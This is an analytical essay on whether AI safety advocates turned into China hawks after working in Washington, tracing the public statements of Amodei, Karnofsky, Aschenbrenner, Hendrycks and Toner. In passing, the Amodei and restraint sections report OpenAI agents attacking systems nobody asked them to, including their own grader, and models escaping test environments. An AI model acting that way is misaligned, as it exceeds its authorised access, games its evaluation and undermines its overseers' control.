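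One reply suggested that AI safety advocates in Washington may have hardly changed their views. The commenter remembered effective altruists being "much bigger" on the need to beat China two to four years earlier, and thought this had been the mainstream position just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If most of the movement later turned against racing while its policy staff kept the older view, the staff would now look unusually hawkish.

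Someone else replied that this did not match their experience, but some written evidence supports it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the blogger Scott Alexander's reasons for disliking a slowdown, and the first is the danger of losing an arms race. A commenter in West's thread quoted a passage in which Alexander called China "the biggest problem" with regulation and asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or China to get it in 2048.

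Alexander also reported telling AI policy people that an agreement with China sounded very hard. They asked whether it was harder than solving the technical problem of aligning AI, and he conceded the point. In this exchange the policy people favoured an agreement, while Alexander, a blogger outside Washington, was worried about China. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that not all hawkish views originated in Washington.

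In his testimony about Dario Amodei, Habryka also said he had heard from many people that "needing to beat China" was one of the main reasons historically given for Anthropic's work on more capable AI, and he was about 80% confident of it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that, as he understands it, Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China when he led the effort to train GPT-3, which came out in 2020. If so, Amodei believed in the China argument, or at least used it with colleagues, well before Anthropic had a policy to promote in Congress.

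### How bad a Chinese-controlled AI would be

Many advocates may want to beat China because of a moral judgement about its values, regardless of how much progress they think it has made. Michael Dickens argued in the thread that racing would be a mistake even if there were only a 5% chance that aligning AI is hard. Habryka replied that this wouldn't persuade most of the hawkish policy people, because they thought an AI aligned with "China's values" would be about as bad as a misaligned one.

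A simple calculation shows how much depends on this judgement. Let r be the extra probability of losing control of AI if America races, and c the amount by which racing reduces the probability that China ends up controlling the most powerful AI. Let b be how bad Chinese control would be, on a scale where losing control counts as 1. Ignoring everything else, racing looks worthwhile if:

c × b > r

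Suppose two people agree about every fact, including that r is 5% and c is 10%. One thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, so b is 1, the left side is 10%, and racing looks worth the risk. The other thinks Chinese control would be a fifth as bad, so b is 0.2, the left side is 2%, and racing looks reckless.

Dickens thought it unreasonable to set b near 1, since China's values presumably include "humans existing and having mostly good experiences". Habryka agreed, but said the opposite view was fairly common among effective altruists in AI policy. People can hold that view sincerely because they fear permanent authoritarian rule. Even a Transformer article that attacks the race story describes some who tell it as "true believers with legitimate concerns".

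For people who expect any superintelligence to escape control, r is so large that no value of b up to 1 would justify racing. According to *China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong discussion, they see a race as a competition for "the privilege of killing everyone".

It would help to know whether advocates' estimates of b, how bad Chinese rule would be, rise after they move to Washington. Better Chinese models are a reason to change c, but they provide little evidence about b. An advocate who raised b from 0.2 to 1 during two years on Capitol Hill could not justify the change by citing DeepSeek, although new evidence of repression in China might justify part of it.

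### How Washington could become more hawkish without any converts

Dickens noticed that the hawks seemed to be concentrated among policy staff and company leaders, and wondered whether there was a systematic reason. He suggested that this could be selection, since people who start AGI companies must already believe in building AGI, or that power might corrupt people and change their minds.

Selection alone can produce a large difference between Washington and everywhere else. Suppose there are 100 safety advocates, of whom 30 are hawkish about China, and that hawks are twice as likely as the others to get a post in Washington. Perhaps congressional offices prefer them, or perhaps they are keener to apply. If 20% of the hawks and 10% of the others get posts, 6 hawks and 7 others move to Washington, and the hawkish share there is:

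6 / (6 + 7) ≈ 46%

Of the 87 advocates who stay behind, 24 (about 28%) are hawks. Someone who knew both groups would find the Washington group much more hawkish, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Promotion can widen the gap. If hawks in Washington are also twice as likely to reach senior positions, the ratio of hawks to others among senior staff becomes 12 to 7, or about 63% hawks. The rumours Habryka passed on were partly about leaders, who have gone through the most rounds of selection.

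Suppose instead that hawks had no advantage, so that the 13 people who moved were typical of the 100. About 4 of them would have been hawks on arrival. If two others then changed their minds, the Washington group would again have 6 hawks out of 13. An observer who met the group only afterwards could not tell whether hawks had been more likely to move or some members had changed their minds after moving. Even someone who knew a few of the members beforehand might miss the two who had changed.

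Habryka claimed that individuals had adopted new views. If he watched the same people change, selection can't explain what he saw. However, they might have been hawkish all along and only started to say so in Washington. Admitting that one wants to beat China also hurts one's standing among effective altruists in Berkeley, where many people think racing is suicidal.

### Richard Ngo and the slippery slope

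In May 2025 the Trump administration was scrapping the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which limited how many advanced AI chips different countries could buy. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI and fears that it will kill everyone, accused the government of giving away America's biggest advantages in the race. He wrote that if the government was going to put winning first, it should at least "try and actually win it".

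Ngo replied that this was a surprisingly common mistake in AI safety, which he called "jumping down the slippery slope". He said that people who think very abstractly see a slide towards some bad outcome as inevitable and feel almost offended when others don't slide, and that he sometimes felt this himself. For example, when a kind shopkeeper charges less than the market price, part of him wants to explain economics to the shopkeeper, even though he likes the low price. He also retold a joke about an engineer who is about to be executed on a guillotine that keeps jamming and points out what is wrong with it.

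A commenter called orthonormal defended Zvi by separating three claims:

- X: it is good for America to build superintelligence fast, before China does.
- Y: America should have rules that make it harder for China to catch up.
- Z: nobody should build superintelligence soon.

Zvi's opponents in the administration accept X but reject Y. Zvi rejects X and accepts Z, which he thinks is also a reason for Y. According to orthonormal, Zvi was only showing his opponents that their belief in X should lead them to accept Y. The post supports this reading, since Zvi says there that he disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of humanity's survival.

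"If you want to win, you should control chips" and "we must win, so we should control chips" recommend the same policy, and an official in a short meeting may not hear the difference. Only the second requires the speaker to want to win, so someone who thinks the race is a disaster can still say the first. If advocates' beliefs drift, they would move from the first statement to the second, and an advocate who always leaves out the "if" might not notice the change.

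Arguing from officials' premises does not logically commit an advocate to them. But to show officials what follows from their premises, an advocate has to study how China might catch up and why a lead is valuable. This kind of one-sided preparation seems to have shifted debaters' own views.

A person's view on building data centres faster helps show which premise they hold, because X is a reason to do it and Z is a reason not to. Views on chip controls don't help, because believers in either premise can support them. In his post, Zvi also complained that the government was neglecting nuclear power for data centres and deterring talented foreigners who wanted to work at American AI companies. Orthonormal's defence does not obviously cover these complaints. Zvi may still have been arguing from the other side's premises. He also had another reason to care about electricity, because officials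 were using the shortage to justify putting data centres in the Gulf, and he expected chips to leak from there to China.

Ngo later mentioned that some safety advocates in Washington had worked on making it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. He saw this as one of many cases in which safety people had found arguments for speeding up some part of AI development. Others might see the visa work as a way to attract safety researchers too, so it isn't proof that those advocates believed in racing.

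Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that Z might not support Y. Ruthenis argued that if nobody should build superintelligence soon, then American mistakes that slow American companies are welcome, possibly including some that help China. Ruthenis thought China had little desire to race. Ruthenis acknowledged that keeping chips under Western control would make a future ban on AGI research easier to enforce, but preferred a few more years before AGI arrived.

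Ngo also complained that telling the government to race properly could make international cooperation harder, even if Zvi's own beliefs stayed the same. The earlier *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* went further and argued that such language affects how people think. It criticized how a safety newsletter had written about competition over chips, and warned that a "them-vs-us mindset" destroys people's ability to think sensibly. The author was predicting an effect on readers and did not report that anyone at the newsletter had changed.

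Advocates can also argue against a race from premises that Washington accepts. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* openly sets aside misuse and misalignment because much of Washington has dismissed them, and makes a geopolitical case instead. It argues that trying to win the race would be a disaster for Americans even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. So the need for an argument that officials will listen to does not by itself explain why so many advocates chose one that favours winning.

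By 2026 Ngo was making the same criticism of *AI 2040*, a scenario about how the world might handle advanced AI. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes him as saying that the scenario's writers "make racing seem like the default option, and not racing seem naive". The reply to Ngo points out that the scenario does discuss regulating AI at home first, and gives reasons to doubt that rivals would trust one another. The United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Someone who expects a race because of that history may be too pessimistic, but did not necessarily get that expectation from lobbying.

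### Changed minds in the first person

No one in these exchanges says that they became a China hawk in Washington and now think their job caused the change. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because people who still work there would risk their jobs by saying so, and people who had persuaded themselves of the hawkish view would think they had just learned more.

Several people do describe changing their minds about the related question of whether Chinese AI would matter. In 2025 a LessWrong post called *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected old predictions that it would not, and accused the forum's members of refusing to admit their mistakes. One came from Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, who had said two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

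Leahy answered that this had been a fair description at the time, when only American companies were encouraging a race, and that other countries had since joined in. He compared the criticism to faulting someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession, because there was one in 2008. He said he had changed his assessment of China and that his more recent podcast appearances would show it. But he did not conclude that America should speed up. He blamed the people whose talk had created the race, and thought the world was now in a worse position.

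Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had criticised the commission's report, took a similar view in the same discussion. He thought DeepSeek's success had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI and had "changed the landscape a lot", but he still saw no evidence that the Chinese state was racing. He would look for something dramatic, such as the government gathering much of the country's computing power into one project. Another commenter had assumed that DeepSeek mostly copied American models, but dropped that view after hearing about strong results from Alibaba and Tencent. All three updated in response to identifiable news, as people should, and the two whose views on racing are known still opposed it. However, none of them had a job making the China argument to officials.

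In the companion thread of November 2024, one commenter said they had become more suspicious of work in Washington. They had come to believe that the effective altruism movement's future AI policy work would probably do more harm than good, partly because they saw effective altruists celebrate the export controls as a great success. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, influenced them more.

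Ngo gives the fullest first-person account, which concerns OpenAI. In *What just happened?* he describes how safety researchers at the leading companies kept finding reasons to help build more powerful AI. He includes beating China among the reasons people at Anthropic gave. He says he joined OpenAI in 2021 largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. When Sam Altman argued that faster progress towards AGI would make it safer, Ngo found himself "flinching away" from the thought that Altman might not mean it. He fully accepted that thought only when he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which contradicted the argument.

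Ngo's experience is a reason to take Habryka's explanation seriously, because it shows a safety researcher's judgement shifting in favour of the people he worked for even though he did not have to argue their case in public. However, this is one person's interpretation, made years later, after he had come to regard much of the field as self-deceived. A vote he cast at the time supports part of his account. While writing the post, Ngo looked up an old article criticising the movement's reluctance to challenge AI companies and discovered that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI, and was horrified to see "how sycophantic my past self was".

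## What prominent advocates said before and after

Richard Ngo could check his memory against a vote he had cast years earlier. Most AI safety advocates have no such record, but a few well-known ones have written about racing or China more than once over the years. Their published statements may reflect tactics as well as belief. They can still be evidence against belief drift, because someone who made the China argument early and has kept making it since probably did not adopt it through lobbying.

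### Holden Karnofsky

In 2021 Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote about two ways of thinking about advanced AI on his blog, Cold Takes. *How to make the best of the most important century?* calls them the "caution" and "competition" frames. People who think in terms of caution worry that someone will build the technology too fast or carelessly, while those who think in terms of competition worry about which country or company gets it first.

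Karnofsky took seriously both the risk of AI with goals of its own and the risk of a struggle between rival powers, but he ranked the first as the worst outcome. He suggested pushing back against hawkish foreign policy and discouraging governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research".

Karnofsky also feared that people would overrate competition. He wrote that they find it more exciting to help the good guys win than to prevent an impersonal accident, and that they are too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up one's own side can also be lucrative. These motives can affect people who never lobby politicians, so if Karnofsky was right, some advocates would have moved towards the competition frame wherever they worked.

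By 2025 Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, one of the companies that investors were funding to build powerful AI. In an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He rejected the idea that developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him, he thought Anthropic was successfully walking a "thin line" while racing to win.

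That is a large change in what Karnofsky was willing to help with, but it concerns companies more than countries. Developers who race because they want to won't stop when a careful company drops out, so that company has a reason to keep competing whatever China does. Karnofsky also had a personal interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. They were already married when he wrote the 2021 post, though the company was worth far less then. Habryka had named Karnofsky among the people he wanted to hear from about China, and the 2021 post shows that Karnofsky started out far from hawkish.

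### Dario Amodei

Amodei was making the China argument in public by July 2023, eighteen months before DeepSeek released R1. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) urged senators to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to finished models, partly to maintain America's lead. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. He argued that controls on the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to regulate its own companies without losing its lead.

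Amodei was also unusually open about tactics in his testimony. He told the senators that threats to humanity as a whole were abstract and distant, which made them "hard to approach from a policy perspective". He said it might be best to approach them indirectly, through more imminent risks. He then spent most of his time on biological weapons, so he was choosing his emphasis from the beginning.

Dario Amodei went further in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage by scaling up quickly and denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then offer autocracies a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, attacked this strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as bad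 for American security. He thought it was gaining ground among AI safety people as well as security officials, some of whom privately called it "crush China".

On 6 January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, published an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. They told the incoming administration that it had a chance to establish "a historic advantage" for America and the free world. R1 came out two weeks later, so it cannot explain their position.

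Between 2023 and the start of 2025, Amodei moved from accepting a domestic slowdown to calling for faster scaling. This part of his record fits drift best. It also fits tactical speech, at least in an article aimed at Trump's advisers. The essay is harder to explain as tactical, because he wrote it for a general audience and published it before the election.

After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, which cost roughly $1 billion, and he expected AI smarter than nearly all humans to need millions. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $100 billion, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about whether controls can stop China from getting millions of chips. This is a good argument, but it leaves little that could count against export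 controls, because supporters could have credited the controls if DeepSeek had built a poor model.

The next month, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how someone who had warned about races came to support export controls. He said he had long thought it very important to keep America ahead, and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". He had told the Senate much the same thing in 2023, so this was not quite the first time, but the testimony supports his claim that he had long held the view. He also said the country would need "some amount of acceleration", though accelerating more would leave it less time to be careful.

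A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the groups that might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He called denying China chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the single most important step. He warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and that an authoritarian country must not get there first.

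By September 2026, Amodei was writing that developers should pursue the same process of self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In eight months, his emphasis had moved from who would achieve it first to whether anyone should pursue it at full speed, which is the opposite of what would be expected from a drift towards racing.

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the one that graded their work. He thought that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of that time about controlling later ones.

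In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that a truly convincing demonstration of danger might change the prospects for cooperation with China. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce such evidence, and he expected to learn a lot in the next year and a half. Nineteen months later, after incidents of roughly the kind he had described, he called for slowing down. People rarely say in advance what would change their minds, so his earlier statement is good evidence that he was responding to events. It isn't conclusive, because the incidents did little damage and Amodei was the judge of what counted as convincing.

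Amodei has had a commercial interest in his position throughout, because chip controls hurt Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot surprised Washington with a strong model that anyone could download. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that he opposed banning such models but wanted mandatory safety tests for all models and policies to slow China's AI development. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that the company had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by firms based in China. This cost Anthropic money but may also have protected it, since some of those customers might have used its models to build competing ones. Amodei's view has been steady for three years, which is evidence against drift, but his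 steady financial interest could also explain that.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's public position changed much faster. In March 2023 he published a blog post complaining that hardly anyone was working on making advanced AI do what people want. He called for more research, and the post was not about beating China. Fifteen months later, in *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that "the free world must prevail".

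He had spent much of the time in between at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to control superintelligence. The company dismissed him in April 2024. By his own account, he had warned its board that its security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He had not worked in Washington or lobbied Congress, so neither new colleagues there nor the habit of arguing to officials can explain his view. New evidence from inside OpenAI may have persuaded him that AGI was close and badly guarded, but outsiders couldn't check it. The public evidence about China was much thinner. R1 was still seven months away, and his case depended largely on the prediction that China's leaders would come to see how important AGI was.

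Aschenbrenner believed in speed before he made his argument about China. As a student, he wrote an economics paper arguing that faster growth can reduce existential risk in the long run, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. By the time he published *Situational Awareness*, he was also setting up an investment firm to profit from AI. An American crash programme would help such a firm, although someone who sincerely expected AGI soon would probably invest in AI anyway. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Nathan Goes to China #3*, lists the essay among the scenarios that help cause the race by predicting it.

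### Dan Hendrycks and Helen Toner

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. The same year, he and two colleagues named an AI race between countries and between companies as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, and suggested international coordination as one remedy.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software to AI developers and the American military. They wrote about deterrence, rivals and national strength. They argued that if one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, the others could sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They opposed an American Manhattan Project because they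 thought China would see it coming and respond, but they wanted America to make more of its own chips and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

Hendrycks's vocabulary changed a great deal in those two years, but he opposed a race in both. In 2025 he was telling people who wanted to win the race that rivals wouldn't let them. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project and DeepSeek's R1 had both appeared in the previous four months, and either was a good reason to discuss the race in military terms. His organisation had also started lobbying, and his co-authors came from defence technology, so the change of tone has several possible causes. He advises Elon Musk's xAI and Scale AI for a dollar a year, and had much less money at stake than Schmidt or Wang.

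Toner has spent longer in Washington's security world than any of the others, having helped to found CSET in 2019. In June 2023 she, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that regulating AI at home would not give China the lead, because Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied on American research. She had by then spent four years among people who took rivalry with China for granted, and the article contradicted one of their favourite arguments.

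Toner was still critical in September 2025, shortly after she became CSET's interim executive director. In an interview with Wiblin, she said that CSET's analysis had helped lead to the chip controls but that the strategy behind them had become muddled. Someone who had become more hawkish would be unlikely to criticize her own institution's best-known success in this way. But her case may not be typical, because she had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI before she joined CSET, while other newcomers to Washington have started with much vaguer views.

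Chinese progress has weakened the factual part of the *Foreign Affairs* article. Other sceptics made much bolder claims. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* quotes one who thought China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with America to build AGI. The claim about resources now looks wrong. So an advocate who became more worried about Chinese competition after January 2025 may simply have been correcting an old mistake.

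### Their positions side by side

The table scores public statements on the four propositions that the label "hawkish on AI" combines. A dash means no score. Karnofsky appears only once because his later remarks, described above, were about companies.

| Speaker and date | China is racing | A Chinese lead is as bad as losing control | Slow China down | Speed America up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | — | Mostly no | No | Unsure, leaning no |
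| Amodei, July 2023 | — | — | Yes | No, accepts a slowdown |
| Amodei, early 2025 | Yes | Close to yes | Yes | Somewhat |
| Amodei, late 2026 | Yes | Close to yes | Yes | No |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Expected it soon | Close to yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | — | — | — | No |
| Hendrycks, 2025 | Partly | — | Partly | No crash programme |
| Toner, 2023 | Doubtful | — | — | No need |
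| Toner, 2025 | — | — | Finds the policy muddled | — |

None of the five clearly came to support racing after going to work in Washington. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the fastest American programme, had never worked in Washington. Amodei moved somewhat towards racing and then away from it, but his support for slowing China hardly changed.

But these are leaders with independent reputations, and three of them ran their own organisations. Habryka was mainly describing policy staff, who have more to lose if they annoy the people they work with. They also seldom publish their views on racing, so the table would miss any who quietly changed their minds.

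### What happened when restraint became easier to voice

Calling for slower AI development became much safer during 2026. Models had escaped from their test environments, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Within a few days of one another in September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown. More than 1,100 people at the leading labs signed an open letter about the frontier, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

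These events partially test the explanations for advocates' hawkish language. Advocates who used the race argument only because officials listened to it should have returned to urging caution once officials would tolerate that, while those who had talked themselves into wanting a race should have been slower to give it up.

Some people kept the race argument. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts about the importance of winning, but he is a commentator, not an AI safety advocate who might have been converted. In its 2026 policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic itself insisted that democracies must lead in AI and described the main task as not "squandering our advantage" in computing power.

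Amodei combined the two arguments. In the September essay, as quoted by Bauschard, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that projects linked to the Communist Party would take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and that if those projects kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily. He concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed.

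Amodei thought an extra year or two of research on controlling AI would greatly reduce the danger. His colleague Chhabra put the American lead over China at six to nine months in 2026. If democracies slowed down enough to use up the whole lead, they would be three to six months short of one year and 15 to 18 months short of two. They would also end up level with China, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that being evenly matched would put America in "a very bad dilemma". To get the remaining time, they would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. This is a reason to support both chip controls and talks, so an advocate who wants both need not have changed their views.

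Amodei kept this position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full self-improvement by AI, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He welcomed the hotline and wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

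*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer, complained that Amodei openly sought to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's help. If Amodei had been choosing his words only to get an agreement with China, he would probably have left out the argument about chips. He may have kept it because he believes it, because his company benefits, because he still needed American officials to listen, or because it would have been awkward to drop a position he had defended for three years.

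Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein considered how to get China to agree to a pacing deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign one that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks America should be ready to threaten trade restrictions (the "throttling" in the title) to win a deal that slows both countries.

Under Amodei's plan, America keeps its export controls, the policy hawks favour most, while it negotiates and hopes to keep its lead. Salib and Goldstein instead treat the restrictions as a means of getting an agreement, and they see a lasting American lead as an obstacle to one.

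The threat would work only if China believed that America would carry it out and would ease off once China complied. China might also act sooner for fear of falling further behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

The company leaders' return to caution does not show what they had believed before, because the evidence and the audience changed at almost the same time. The organisation METR published its investigation of the OpenAI incident on 26 August, Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and Trump met Xi that month. Leaders who had always wanted to slow down and had been waiting for a good moment would have spoken up then, and so would leaders whom the incident had just persuaded. The two explanations would predict different behaviour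 if the evidence changed but the audience did not, for example if a year passed without further incidents while officials stayed open to restraint. Leaders persuaded by the incident might then relax somewhat, while those who had always wanted to slow down would keep asking for it.

Commercial interests changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slower progress. A leading company may gain from rules that keep its rivals from catching up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably, and their companies were behind. Companies that are behind may want a slowdown so that they can catch up.

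The calls for restraint limit how far these leaders' beliefs could have drifted. If years of talking about China had made them want a race for its own sake, one summer of bad news probably would not have made them ask for a slower one. But they had less to revise in their views of how bad a Chinese lead would be, and Amodei did not soften his at all.

### Asking advocates directly

Anonymous surveys would be better evidence than speeches and essays. Karnofsky mentioned an informal one in a 2021 post, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was to result from humanity doing too little technical safety research, or from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Some estimates were below 5% and others were above 95%.

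The survey did not ask about China or racing, but the spread of answers is relevant because the case for racing depends on how likely people think loss of control is. People who have worked on AI safety for years can therefore disagree about racing even if they agree about China, without Washington having influenced either side.

Tegmark has the impression that the AI safety community has increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely" because it considers superintelligence inevitable. He belongs firmly to the other camp, and his impression is not based on a count. The racing camp, as he describes it, includes people who want their own company to win as well as people who want their country to win.

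To detect belief drift, researchers would have to survey the same advocates anonymously at least twice, asking about each of the four propositions separately. A single survey could show how many advocates favour racing today, but not how many used to oppose it. Researchers would also need to record when each advocate began making the China argument and whether they had moved to Washington. The most useful question would be how bad advocates think a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control of AI.
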